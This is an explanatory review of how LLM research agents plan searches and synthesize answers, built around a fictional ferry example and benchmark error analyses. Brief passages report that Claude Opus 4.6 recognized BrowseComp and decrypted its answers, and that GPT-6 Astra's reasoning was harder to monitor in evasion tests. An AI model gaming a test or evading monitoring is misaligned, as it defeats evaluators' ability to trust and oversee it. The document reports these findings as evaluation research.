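# Planning failures and answer-synthesis failures in LLM research agents

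## How a research agent works and how its answers are scored

A research agent is a language model that takes a question, repeatedly searches and reads outside sources, and then writes an answer or a report. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer one. Unlike a chatbot that draws only on its training, a research agent chooses what to look for and should base its answer on what it finds. The agent itself can fail in two ways. In a planning failure, it looks for the wrong thing, looks in the wrong place or order, or stops at the wrong time. In an answer-synthesis failure, it writes something that the evidence it gathered does not support. Other failures come from the sources, such as when a search engine misses a page in its own index.

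### The loop, followed through one question

Suppose a user asks, "How many passengers did the ferry that permanently replaced the *Corvina* on the Maren Island route carry in its first full calendar year of service?" The ships, island and figures in this example are fictional. A single search is unlikely to answer this question, because it names neither the new ferry nor the year. A correct run takes three steps.

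| Step | Sub-query | Suitable source | Evidence there | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which ferry permanently replaced the *Corvina*? | The port authority's website | The *Corvina* retired in May 2011. The *Petrel* covered the summer on charter, then the *Halcyon* took over for good. | The *Halcyon* |
| 2 | When did the *Halcyon* enter service? | The local newspaper's archive | First crossing on 12 September 2011. The operator forecasts 450,000 passengers a year. | First full calendar year: 2012 |
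| 3 | How many passengers did the *Halcyon* carry in 2012? | The national statistics office | 131,000 in 2011; 412,000 in 2012; 437,000 in 2013 | 412,000 |

The answer is 412,000. The order of the steps matters because the agent cannot ask about the *Halcyon* until it has the name, and cannot pick the right row of the statistics until it has the year. The sources also contain details that could mislead the agent. The *Petrel* replaced the *Corvina*, but only for a summer. The figure of 131,000 covers less than four months, and 450,000 is a forecast.

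The agent first interprets the question. The word "permanently" excludes the *Petrel*, and "first full calendar year" excludes 2011. The agent then splits the question into sub-queries, which are smaller questions it can send to a source, and chooses a source for each. A search typically returns a ranked list with a title, an address and a snippet for each result. The agent has to open a page to read more than the snippet. After reading, it decides whether to continue. The newspaper article, for example, gives the year but only a forecast of the traffic, so the agent should search again. Once it judges the evidence sufficient, it stops searching and writes the answer.

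Surveys describe this process in two slightly different ways. *Deep Research* (2025) presents a pipeline of four stages: planning, question developing, web exploration and report generation. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes systems converging on a cycle in which the agent plans, retrieves, reads, updates and synthesizes. The cycle is closer to what happens in the ferry example. An agent that doesn't know about the *Petrel* at the start has to revise its sub-queries when the port authority's page mentions a second ship. It therefore plans before the first search and again after every result.

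Real runs are much longer than three steps. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) recorded one open model's runs on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions about hard-to-find facts on the web. The model, which has about 30 billion parameters, averaged 47 steps per question. *DR Tulu 2*, by Chen, Faria and colleagues, reports that a single practice run during training often takes hundreds of searches.

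### Short answers and reports

The ferry question has a short answer that anyone can check. If a user instead asks what the new ferry changed for Maren Island, the agent has to write a report on fares, jobs, house prices and whatever else turns out to matter. Yu and colleagues call the first kind of task "deep search" and the second "deep research", and give a simple formal model of each.

In both models the agent has three possible actions: search the web, fetch a page, or stop. For a short-answer task with question $q$, the agent's history at step $t$ is

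$$h_t = (q,\; o_{1:t},\; a_{1:t-1}),$$

that is, the question, everything the agent has observed so far ($o$) and every action it has taken so far ($a$). From this history the agent chooses its next action. A search action carries a query $u_t$ and returns the top $k$ results, and a fetch action returns the content of one page. When the agent stops, it outputs an answer $\hat{y}$ together with the set of evidence $E_T$ behind it.

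In the report model, searching and fetching build up a pool of documents $\mathcal{D} = \{d_1, \ldots, d_n\}$, and the agent then writes the report

$$r = f_\theta(q, \mathcal{D}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the language model. Yu and colleagues judge the report by three measures: factual grounding $G(r, \mathcal{D})$, consistency across sources $C(r, \mathcal{D})$, and completeness $U(r, q)$. The first two compare the report with what the agent gathered, while completeness compares it with what the user asked. A report can therefore be perfectly faithful to a thin pool of documents and still leave out half the subject.

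No symbol stands for a plan, because the plan shows up only in the actions the agent chooses given its history. Planning errors are bad choices of action, and they determine what ends up in $\mathcal{D}$. Synthesis errors arise in $f_\theta$, the step from documents to text. The notation treats all of $\mathcal{D}$ as available when the agent writes. This is an idealization that matters for long runs, because many agents compress or discard earlier material when their working memory fills up. An agent may have read the statistics office's table but no longer have it in view when it writes.

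*Characterizing Deep Research* (Java, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that deep research is defined by the number of concepts the agent has to explore, not by the length of its report. Java, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) later added rough thresholds. A deep research task typically requires at least 20 passages of text, found through at least ten queries, and includes at least one subtask that takes non-trivial reasoning. By that standard, neither the ferry question nor a ten-page report padded out from three web pages qualifies. This seems right as an account of what makes the search hard, but the form of the output still matters a great deal for scoring, because a single number is far easier to mark than ten pages of prose.

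### One open index or many closed sites

In their model, Yu and colleagues assume an open web with a single search engine. The port authority's page, the newspaper article and the statistics table all appear in the same ranked list, and even a vague query may bring up the right one. This changes when websites block outside crawlers and offer their own interfaces. The research agent then becomes a user agent, which acts for the user among sources it does not control. A site may run a content agent, which searches only that site and returns evidence. In *AgentWebBench*, Zhong, Shen and Xiong (2026) simulate such a web with 100 sites.

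In the notation above, a search action now needs two parts, a site $s$ and a query $u$. If the user agent sends the third sub-query to the ferry operator and the operator publishes no passenger counts, the query fails however well it is worded. The user agent also sees only what the content agent passes on. If the statistics office's agent returns the row for 2011 but omits the one for 2012, the user agent can't look up the missing row itself because it has no index of its own.

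Librarians and computer scientists faced a similar problem long before language models, in federated search, where one query goes to several separate collections. They treated choosing the collections and merging the results as separate problems, each with its own methods.

### Reference answers, rubrics and judges

For short questions, a benchmark provides a reference answer that counts as correct. Exact matching would be too strict, since it would reject "about 412 thousand people" when the reference is "412,000". Most benchmarks therefore use an LLM judge, a second language model that compares the agent's answer with the reference. A cruder alternative is token-level F1, which measures how many words the two answers share.

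Reports need a different scoring method. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *DRBench Pro* that an open-ended question has many valid reports, and that one reference text rarely contains everything relevant. Checking each statement for accuracy is not enough either, because it doesn't penalize omissions. Reports are therefore usually scored with rubrics, each a specific requirement that a judge can mark as met or unmet. A rubric for the Maren Island report might ask whether it explains that the *Halcyon* replaced the *Corvina*.

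Huang and colleagues generated their rubrics automatically. They started from 48 Wikipedia articles and followed links outward for up to three hops to build a tree of related topics around each article. A language model then selected groups of ten branches from each tree and wrote, for each group, a research request and one rubric per link. This produced 144 requests and 44,102 rubrics, or about 306 per report. The agent sees only the request. The judge's verdicts are used to calculate a breadth score and a depth score. Breadth weighs the ten branches equally. Depth is higher when the report follows a chain of related topics, and it gives most weight to the chains that the report develops best. Overall coverage is the geometric mean of the two, $\sqrt{BD}$, so a low score on either lowers it.

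The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agrees with human labels at a macro-F1 of 0.893 (F1 combines precision and recall, and "macro" means averaged over the labels). That is good enough for ranking agents, but less reliable for explaining a single omission in one report, because the judge will probably get a fair number of the roughly 300 verdicts per report wrong.

Java and colleagues take a middle course by scoring the output as a list of claims, measuring precision (the share of the agent's claims that are right) and recall (the share of the expected claims that it found). Under all these methods, an agent that searches the live web can score differently from one month to the next because pages change and disappear. *DR³-Eval* (2026) calls this problem fundamental. Some benchmarks avoid it by using a frozen copy of the web or of Wikipedia.

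### What a final score leaves out

Three runs on the ferry question could all end with the same wrong answer, 131,000, for different reasons. In the first, a planning failure, the agent never asks when the *Halcyon* entered service and assumes that 2011 was its first full year. In the second, a retrieval failure, the agent asks for the 2012 figure, but the statistics office's search tool returns only the row for 2011. In the third, a synthesis failure, the agent has the whole table and the date of the first crossing but copies the wrong row. A judge with the reference answer would mark all three wrong, so a developer couldn't tell from the score which part to repair.

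Correct answers can also hide errors in an agent's work. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 label the errors in runs by GPT-5-mini. On the XBench-DS benchmark, GPT-5-mini answered 41% of the questions correctly, but GPT-5 found only 19% of the runs free of planning or reasoning errors. So at least 22% of the runs reached the right answer despite a flagged error. Some of GPT-5's labels will be wrong, but the gap is wide.

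To find out what happened in a run, researchers read its trace, which records the agent's visible reasoning, its queries, the results and the final answer. The three ferry runs have quite different traces. But a trace contains only the reasoning that the model writes out, and models may be writing out less of it. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of a model released in September 2026, that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that asked the models to evade monitoring. OpenAI attributes this partly to Astra's ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. The trace still records the queries and results, so a missing sub-query is easier to establish than a misreading.

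### How good the agents are in late 2026

The best agents are close to the maximum score on BrowseComp. In October 2026, Steel.dev's public leaderboard listed GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra at 92.2% with four agents working in parallel. GPT-6 Astra reached 91.5% as a single agent, and Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, reached 91.2%. Claude Mythos 5 scored highest, with 93.3% using several agents and 88.0% using one, according to Anthropic documentation cited by R&D World (2026). Small models have also improved. Chen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model that scored 44.6%.

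These scores measure whole systems, so each depends partly on the harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control loop around the model. According to Steel.dev's notes, Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba, scores 78.6% when the harness discards all old context and 69.0% when it uses a simple scheme to condense it, with the same weights.

The scores also count some answers that the agents did not find by research. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that BrowseComp answers have leaked into papers, blog posts and code repositories, where an agent can come across them. It also reports cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognized the test and decrypted its answers.

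Agents score much lower on reports. The best agent on DRBench Pro, Claude Opus 5, reaches 57.04% overall coverage, against 90.8% on BrowseComp. GPT-5.6 Sol falls from 90.4% to 47.80%. The missing 43% and 52% are not error rates, because the metric gives no credit for rubrics the judge marks as partially satisfied, and a sound report that approaches the subject differently loses points for every hidden topic it omits. Scores also depend on whether the agent searches the source of the rubrics. Qwen3.8 Max scores 36.53% with its own web search and 47.94% when it searches a fixed copy of Wikipedia, from which Huang and colleagues drew the rubrics. Even with these allowances, agents have far more room to improve at covering a subject than at finding a fact.

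The agents whose failures researchers have studied most closely are much weaker than these leaders. The two models in Yu and colleagues' short-answer study, MiroThinker-30B and GPT-5-mini, answered 17% and 15% of their BrowseComp questions correctly. Their mix of errors may well differ from that of an agent that fails on one question in ten.

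## Planning failures before the first search

A research agent can go wrong before its first search. If its plan leaves out a fact that the answer depends on, careful reading of the search results won't supply it. One can test a plan by asking whether the agent would have the right answer after carrying out every step perfectly. Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, similarly define an incorrect plan as one that cannot lead to the correct answer even when executed without error.

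The Data Agent Benchmark tests agents that answer questions from databases instead of web pages. Each of its 104 questions needs information from at least two databases. One question is which decade's books have the highest average rating. An agent averaged each book's ratings, then averaged those averages within each decade. This plan gives every book the same weight regardless of how many reviews it has, so it can produce a wrong answer even when the agent's arithmetic is correct. Suppose a decade has only two books, one with a single five-star review and one with 99 reviews averaging three stars. The agent's plan gives 4.0, while the average over all 100 reviews is 3.02.

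For a research agent, the test should also cover the choice of sources. Write the plan as a list of sub-queries $q_1, \ldots, q_n$, a source $s_i$ for each, and a rule $g$ for combining the answers. Let $s_i(q_i)$ be the best answer to $q_i$ that the source holds. The plan is faulty if

$$g\big(s_1(q_1), \ldots, s_n(q_n)\big) \neq a^*,$$

where $a^*$ is the correct answer to the user's question. A later sub-query may contain the answer to an earlier one, such as the name of a ship. Since $s_i(q_i)$ is what the source holds, and not what its search engine happens to return, a bad search engine does not make a plan faulty. Ma and colleagues draw the category more narrowly. They reserve "incorrect plan" for mistakes in the logic and count a wrong table or column separately.

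### Four requirements on a plan

A plan for a multi-step question passes the test if it meets four conditions. The answers to its sub-queries must together answer the question. Each sub-query must be answerable from an available source. Any sub-query that depends on an earlier answer must wait for it. The plan must also include every restriction in the user's question.

A sound plan for the ferry question is to find the ship, then its starting date, then the passenger count for its first full calendar year. Each plan below fails to meet one requirement.

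| Requirement | Faulty plan | Result of perfect execution |
|---|---|---|
| The answers settle the question | Find the ship and its starting date, then look up how many passengers the island's port handled in 2012 | A total for all ships, with no way to separate out the *Halcyon* |
| Every sub-query has an answer | Add up the *Halcyon*'s daily passenger counts for 2012 | Nothing, because nobody publishes daily counts |
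| Dependencies are in order | Send all three sub-queries at once | The agent has to guess the ship and the year when it writes to the statistics office |
| No restriction is lost | Find the count for the ship's first calendar year | 131,000, the partial figure for 2011 |

The plan that omits the word "full" is the most dangerous of these because it leads the agent to report a well-sourced number with confidence, while the other plans lead to a visible gap or a guess.

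A second model can check part of this before the agent starts. In *Agent-Oriented Planning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), a checking model lists the key elements of the user's request, matches them against the sub-tasks, and points out what is missing or redundant. In initial experiments without this check, plans for more than 15% of requests had such defects, even though the planner had detailed instructions. This matching would catch the missing "full", but it would probably pass the plan that relies on daily counts, because that plan covers every element of the question. A checker that looks at one step at a time would also miss steps in the wrong order. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes this error in database agents whose individual operations are all valid.

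### Where plans go wrong

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang et al., 2026) tests planning separately from execution. In 1,109 of its 4,209 cases, a model has to write a complete plan and a sequence of tool calls before it receives any feedback. The model is instructed to assume that every tool works and that the task has a solution. Gemini 3 Pro then checks the plan for six types of error, and one plan can have several. The table gives results for four of the 12 models.

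| Share of plans (%) | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 74.5 | 71.3 | 64.1 | 19.5 |
| Misunderstands the goal | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Leaves out part of the task | 2.9 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 33.5 |
| Violates a constraint | 16.4 | 16.7 | 24.4 | 43.7 |
| Has faulty logic | 6.3 | 6.9 | 11.4 | 36.4 |
| Misuses a tool | 2.3 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 15.2 |
| Invents facts or tools | 3.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 9.3 |

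All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones should do better. The mix of errors is more informative than the level.

**Misread intent.** An agent that looked up how many passengers the *Halcyon* can hold would have misunderstood the ferry question. This error is rare in Sun and colleagues' results, making up only about 1% to 4% of incorrect plans for the four models above. It seems to matter more for open-ended reports, which makes sense because a request for a report leaves more of what the user wants unsaid. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) puts failure to understand requirements at 10.55% of the failures it classifies, and rigid planning at 5.60%.

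**Dropped and added constraints.** For 11 of the 12 models, violating a constraint is the most common error in complete plans. In a typical case from Ma and colleagues, the question asks for English-language fiction with a perfect average rating of 5.0, but the agent never applies the rating condition. An agent can also add restrictions that nobody requested. On a question about children's books, one agent loaded only 200 reviews and 500 books, so it based its answer on an arbitrary subset of the data.

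Some constraints do not appear in the request. *DeepPlanning* (2026) analyzes 140 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.5 on travel and shopping tasks. The 80 travel runs contained 86 violations of unstated constraints, such as booking flights for four people when only two tickets were left. A checklist drawn from the user's words would miss these constraints. Misunderstanding a constraint is less common than many other errors in deep research, but *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) links it to a higher probability that the run fails.

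**Wrong decomposition.** *DSABench* (Luo, Wu and Xu, 2026) studies requests that an agent has to divide among several databases. One is for the types of vocals in a song that shares its title with a film that rents for 0.99 and has fewer than three copies in stock. A film database holds the title, and a music database holds the vocals. An agent that picks both databases but queries them independently has no title to search for in the music database.

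Their experiments also show how much the wording of sub-queries matters. When agents sent the user's whole request to every database, 7.9% to 12.4% of the required database queries were correct, depending on the model. When they wrote a separate sub-query for each database, 16.2% to 22.4% were correct. With the benchmark's own sub-queries, the figure was 34.1% to 44.2%, although some of those contained conditions that the user's request left out. Success on complete tasks barely changed when the agents wrote their own sub-queries (6.9% to 9.7%, against 6.7% to 7.5% when they sent the whole request), because a task fails if any part of it is wrong.

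**Wrong source.** DSABench tasks come with catalogues of 11 to 166 databases, and the agent has to choose the ones it needs. The best combination of model and search method, GPT-5.6 Sol with a routing agent called Hermes, named exactly the right set in 60.55% of the 815 tasks. Even a few irrelevant options make choosing harder. When Sun and colleagues added two to ten plausible but useless tools to a set of planning tasks, GPT-5's share of correct plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4%.

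**An agent can plan steps that sound plausible but that its tools cannot carry out.** *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (Lu, Li and Huo, 2025) calls this "unrealistic planning". Sun and colleagues tested for it by removing a tool that the task required. In 75% of cases, GPT-5 recognized that the task was impossible, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 16%. Models also struggled when the request referred to information they did not have, such as something the user had mentioned in a phone call. The best of the 12 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused or asked for clarification in 65% of these cases, and GPT-5 did so in 40%. A research agent with this weakness will base its plan on a source that does not exist or guess at the missing information.

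### How often the plan is at fault

Ma and colleagues ran three agents on the Data Agent Benchmark, five times per question. The best, GPT-5.5, answered 57% correctly. To find out why answers were wrong, two of the researchers read 30 failed runs on one dataset and defined five categories: no attempt, incorrect plan, wrong data, incorrect implementation, and technical failure. GPT-5 then labelled 196 wrong answers, one per question and agent. It was given the question, the trace and the correct answer, and instructed to ignore exploratory steps that did not feed into the result.

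GPT-5 classified 57% of the wrong answers as incorrect implementation, 31% as an incorrect plan, 11% as the wrong data and 1% as no attempt. Many implementation errors came from rigid text matching. One agent's search pattern for "MALE" also matched "FEMALE", so the agent mislabelled patients' sex. For research agents, choosing the wrong data source should also count as a planning failure, which brings planning's share to 42% of the wrong answers.

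That figure is uncertain. One researcher relabelled 30 runs and agreed fully with GPT-5 on 20, partly on three, and not at all on seven. A newer judge, GPT-5.4, relabelled the whole set and put incorrect plans at 42% and incorrect implementation at 44%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was between 0.42 and 0.46 for plans, data and implementation. Both judges rank the categories in the same order, as Ma and colleagues point out, but a gap of two percentage points is weak evidence for a ranking.

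The instructions to the judge explain some of the disagreement. Their example of an incorrect implementation is computing an average by dividing by the number of distinct items instead of the number of records. This is almost the same mistake as averaging the averages of books, which Ma and colleagues present as an incorrect plan. The instructions also count stopping too early as an incorrect plan, so the 31% includes some mistakes that the agents made well after they had started. Yu and colleagues give premature stopping its own category, which is more useful here because an agent with a perfect initial plan can still stop too soon. Both judges found that planning and implementation errors are each common on this benchmark, and that choosing the wrong data is much less common.

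DSABench gives a different picture because it makes choosing sources much harder. Luo and colleagues distinguish nine kinds of failure, roughly in the order in which they can occur. A search of the catalogue may miss a needed database. The agent may overlook a database it could see, or add one it does not need. It may choose the right databases but connect them wrongly, or fail to pass a result to the query that depends on it. If the request is ambiguous, it may settle on the wrong reading, or ask the user and then ignore the reply. It may write a sub-query that misstates what one database should contribute. Finally, the database query may be wrong. All but the first and last of these are planning failures.

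Luo and colleagues do not count each kind of failure separately, but they do report how many tasks the agent got through at each stage. In one configuration, Claude Opus 5 found the right databases in the equivalent of 482.5 of the 815 tasks (each reading of an ambiguous task counts as half). Of those, it also got the structure right in 282, and it completed 94. The choice of databases therefore accounted for 46% of its failures, the structure for 28% and execution for 26%. These shares are not directly comparable with those from the Data Agent Benchmark, because a task that fails at the first stage is not counted as failing at a later one. The difference is still large, probably because an agent choosing among dozens of databases has far more opportunity to choose badly than one that starts with a short list.

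The loss at the structure stage probably overstates how often agents get the order wrong. To pass, an agent must also name the type of task, so it fails for a wrong label just as it does for a missing dependency. On tasks where one query depended on another, agents that had found the right databases put them in the correct order 87.5% to 100% of the time. There were only about 20 such tasks per model, and the chains were short, but ordering a known set of sources does not seem to be the main difficulty.

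Lu and colleagues sort failures in a third way, by the component that caused them. They gave 34 tasks in web crawling, data analysis and file handling to three agent frameworks, each with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Of the 204 runs, 104 failed. Three of the researchers read the logs and identified 19 causes, which they grouped under planning, execution and response generation. The planning causes are improper decomposition, unrealistic planning, and "failed self-refinement", in which the agent keeps repeating steps that have already failed.

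The models are now too old for their success rates to matter, but the classification offers an alternative to the perfect-execution test. Lu and colleagues' frameworks have a separate planner, and a planning error is anything that planner gets wrong, at any point in the run. This definition helps a developer decide which component to fix, but it doesn't carry over well to a research agent in which one model plans, searches and writes. It also groups repeated failures late in a run with a bad start.

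### Ambiguous questions and lucky plans

The perfect-execution test compares a plan with the correct answer, but an ambiguous question may have several correct answers. A user who asks how many passengers the *Halcyon* carried "in its first year" might mean 2011, the twelve months after the first crossing, or 2012. DSABench includes 105 tasks that can each be read in two ways. One is the question "How many courses are offered by the department?" The catalogue contains one database for a physics department and another for a department of computer information systems, and the user does not say which department they mean.

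Luo and colleagues score every plan against both readings, at half weight each. Agents found exactly the right source in 17.8% to 19.8% of cases without asking the user, and in 58.3% to 61.4% with one clarifying question. An agent that identified both candidates and picked one at random would score 50%. The scoring may explain why agents fell so far below that without asking. An agent that selects both databases matches neither reading exactly and gets no credit, even though reporting both numbers is arguably the best response when the user is not available.

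Under a fairer rule, a plan would be faulty if it serves none of the reasonable readings, or if it adopts one without saying so when the choice changes the answer. Asking the user, answering both versions, or stating the chosen interpretation would all be acceptable. *AgentRx* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed runs, uses a similar checklist that separates misunderstanding the user's intent from lacking information that only the user or a tool could provide. But asking takes the user's time, so an agent should do it only when the request leaves something open. One of the planners that Lu and colleagues tested stopped to ask whether it should use a linear analysis when the task had already specified one.

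The opposite problem is a poor plan that reaches the right answer. Suppose the *Halcyon* had made its first crossing on 1 January 2011. A plan that drops the word "full" would then produce the correct figure, because the ship's first calendar year would also be its first full one. Read literally, the perfect-execution test would pass this plan, even though it would fail for a ferry that started partway through a year. The test works better if it also requires that the plan's steps would still lead to the right answer had the facts they look up been different. Under that condition, the plan is faulty even though the run succeeds. An agent that sends ten unnecessary sub-queries and gets a sound answer has wasted money, but its plan is not wrong.

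Benchmarks differ on whether to count a flawed plan as a failure when the run succeeds, and on whether to penalize a plan for unnecessary steps. Ma and colleagues label only failed runs, so they don't count flawed plans that succeed by luck. DSABench fails any plan that includes an unnecessary database, while Sun and colleagues tell their judge not to penalize a longer plan that works.

Faulty plans that succeed appear to be common. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o plan and carry out 200 tasks from τ²-bench, where agents handle customer-service requests. The judge accepted only 35% of the plans, yet the average reward was 0.56 out of 1. Even if every accepted plan earned the full reward, the rejected plans must have contributed at least 0.21 of that average. The same calculation gives at least 0.19 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 0.26 for a large Qwen model. The judge may have been too strict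 in some cases, and the agents could depart from their plans once they saw the results of the first steps.

Better plans still lead to better results. After one round of criticism and revision, the judge accepted 65.5% of GPT-4o's plans, and the average reward rose to 0.63. Reward rose much less than the acceptance rate. For deep research agents, *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* likewise finds that errors within a run are closely related to a wrong final answer but not equivalent to one. The number of faulty plans is therefore a poor estimate of how many answers better planning would correct.

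### What the agent could have known

A serious objection to all of this is that hindsight can make a reasonable plan look careless. An agent plans before it has the facts. At the start of the ferry question, it hasn't yet come across the *Petrel* or found out that the statistics office publishes annual figures but no daily ones. A judge reading the finished trace alongside the correct answer has all of this information, as GPT-5 did when it labelled the runs on the Data Agent Benchmark.

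A plan only needs to include a way of finding the facts. The agent can keep the word "permanently" in its sub-query without knowing that a temporary ferry existed, and it can check what the statistics office publishes before relying on daily counts. A wrong guess is excusable only if the agent had no way to check it, so it is fair to judge a plan against the user's request, the descriptions of the available tools and sources, and whatever the agent could have looked up before committing to the plan.

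Ma and colleagues' experiments give this reply some support. In the main runs, the agents received hints that defined specialist terms and described how the researchers had scrambled the data. Removing these hints barely changed accuracy, which went from 57% to 58% for GPT-5.5, from 48% to 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 52% to 48% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A lack of advance information was evidently not the main reason the agents failed.

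In a dataset on US government spending, the contract numbers were distorted differently from row to row. Agents without the hint never noticed and returned wrong answers. The distorted numbers were in the tables they were querying, so by the standard above it is fair to criticize the agents for missing them. But knowing about the problem was not enough to solve it, since Claude and Gemini scored slightly lower on this dataset with the hint than without it.

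Hiding the correct solution from the judge would remove the hindsight but lower the judge's agreement with human labels. In Sun and colleagues' tests on 720 plans, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with humans about whether a plan was correct 92.2% of the time when it had a reference plan and 80.8% when it did not. The human annotators also knew the reference plans, which may account for part of the gap. It seems better to show the judge a working solution and tell it to accept any other plan that would also work. Gemini 3 Pro accepted 92.6% of 54 plans that differed from the reference but that humans considered correct.

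The objection does hold when the missing information is in neither the request nor the sources. Luo and colleagues found such a case in their own benchmark. One request is for, among other things, the titles on a particular user's movie list and the titles of movies from before 2000. The queries behind the official answer also require that the user be eligible for a trial, and they return only five of the older titles. The request includes neither condition. An agent that returns every matching title has planned correctly for the request it received, but the benchmark will mark it wrong. Luo and colleagues cannot estimate how many of their 815 tasks have similar defects.

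## Planning failures during the search

After every result, an agent decides whether to continue with its plan, change it or stop. The perfect-execution test still works when applied to the remaining steps. Suppose the statistics office's website is down when the agent requests the *Halcyon*'s passenger count. The original plan was sound, but more requests to that site won't complete it, so the agent needs another source, such as the port authority's annual report. If the agent stops, no steps remain, so it passes the test only if the evidence it already has is adequate.

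| Failure | What the agent does | Example from the ferry question |
|---|---|---|
| Ineffective query | Sends a query too vague or misdirected to return what it needs | Searches for "new island ferry numbers" |
| Reliance on snippets | Takes an answer from the list of results without opening a page it needed to check | Reports 450,000 from a snippet that omits the word "forecast" |
| Unproductive detour | Spends several steps on pages that cannot help | Reads about the company that chartered out the *Petrel* |
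| Repeated loop | Runs nearly the same search again and gets nothing new | Rewords "*Halcyon* passengers 2012" six times |
| Failure to change a blocked plan | Keeps to a source or method that no longer works | Keeps requesting the statistics office's page while the site is down |
| Stopping too early | Answers, or gives up, before it has adequate evidence | Answers 131,000 after finding only the row for 2011 |

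These categories overlap. Yu and colleagues label a repeated query an "ineffective query" and a repeated navigation loop a "rabbit hole trap", a category that also covers detours. An agent that keeps rewording a search because its source is offline could reasonably receive either label.

### Poor queries and loops

In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the correct answer is "The Light". The agent searched for bands with "Saint" in their names, then for music videos about grief between mother and child, then for national tragedies. Each query was a new guess that didn't build on earlier results, and the agent never opened a page or settled on a candidate.

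Agents also reword queries without retrieving many new documents. *ITER* (2026) examined 26,482 runs by the agent Tongyi DeepResearch, in which each search returned ten documents. On average, 7.6 were new on the second search and only 3.9 from the eighth search onward.

Loops are common outside benchmarks too. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long et al., 2026) analyzed 14.4 million requests that agents sent to a public search service in the second half of 2025. In a labelled sample, 32% of follow-up queries were near-duplicates of the previous query, and only 9% broadened the search. In fact-finding sessions, the share of near-duplicates reached 43% by the ninth step. The logs don't record whether the agents succeeded, so some of these repeats may have been sensible retries.

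In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran six open models on BrowseComp-Plus, which has 830 questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Human annotators had marked which documents contain enough to derive each answer, so the study could test whether agents that repeated themselves were less likely to find those documents. The weakest agent, gpt-oss-120b, repeated itself on 5.0% of its moves, and the other five did so on 1.5% or less. These figures are far below 32%, partly because Liu and colleagues count queries as repeats only if they share at least 85% of their words. On the same question, agents that repeated themselves more were slightly less likely to find one of the marked documents, but this effect was no longer significant after controlling for general differences between the agents.

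Frequent changes of direction did no visible harm. Kimi K2.6 moved to a largely new query 70% of the time and had the second-highest accuracy, 69%. Wrong runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as correct ones, probably because the agents kept searching when they still had no answer. Between 48% and 64% of the wrong runs never found a decisive document.

An agent can also keep searching after it has what it needs. *KARL* (2026) describes a run in which the agent kept looking for a ready-made total that it could have calculated from evidence it already had. It stopped after 13 queries without giving an answer.

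### Answering from snippets

In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model in its family, whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. Luna ran one search, received 18 results and opened none of them. It confirmed that he was, citing an old article on PayPal's own site, but Enrique Lores had replaced him five months earlier.

The example comes from a set of 225 facts that changed after the models' training ended. With its normal web search, Luna answered 53.6% of the time without opening a page. To compare models fairly, Walters and colleagues gave Luna and six configurations of open models the same saved search results. Answers based on snippets alone were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. For sports questions, the open models' rates were 20.2% with snippets alone and 2.1% when they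 cited an opened page.

The models chose when to open a page, so the questions where they opened one may differ in other ways from the questions where they didn't. A further experiment helps to rule out those differences as the explanation. Gemma 4 31B was given 50 outdated sports claims. When it had to find the right page itself, it endorsed 14 of them, and it opened no page in any of those 14 cases. When the prompt included the right page, it endorsed none.

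Most answers based only on snippets were still up to date. GLM 5.1, the most accurate agent in Liu and colleagues' comparison, typically opened only two pages per question, although its snippets could be several paragraphs long. Answering from a snippet alone is therefore a planning failure only when the agent had reason to check something the snippet left out, such as the date.

### When to persist and when to adapt

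In February 2025 the forecasting company FutureSearch compared OpenAI's and Perplexity's research tools in *Deep Research - When to Persist and When to Adapt?*. One task was to find the original source of a claim that the United States needs over 200,000 more cybersecurity workers. The claim cited data from the website CyberSeek. OpenAI's tool could not read the site's interactive map, stopped searching, and named the claim as its own source. Perplexity's tool kept searching and found the correct answer, the labour-market data company Lightcast.

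A second question was about the UK's total excess deaths per million people by the end of 2023, according to Our World in Data. Perplexity's tool ran six variants of one search and kept finding the same four or five sources. The figure was available in an interactive chart and in the dataset behind it. OpenAI's tool also failed. It proposed looking at posts by Our World in Data's authors but did not do so.

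An instruction to try harder might have kept OpenAI's tool from failing on the first question, but it would have encouraged Perplexity's tool to run a seventh version of the same search on the second. An instruction to abandon unproductive work sooner would have had the opposite effects. A developer therefore cannot fix both failures by making the agent more persistent or less persistent in every case. FutureSearch's *How Deep Research Agents Fail*, a later version of the post, concludes that developers need to prompt for persistence in some cases and a change of strategy in others.

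In both examples, the agent should have kept the goal and changed the method after reaching an interactive page it couldn't read. Recognizing when a method has stopped working is harder. *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) relies mainly on whether searches still return new documents. The agent should continue as long as they do, and try another method if they don't and parts of the question remain open. By that rule, Perplexity's tool should have switched methods after the second or third search for excess deaths.

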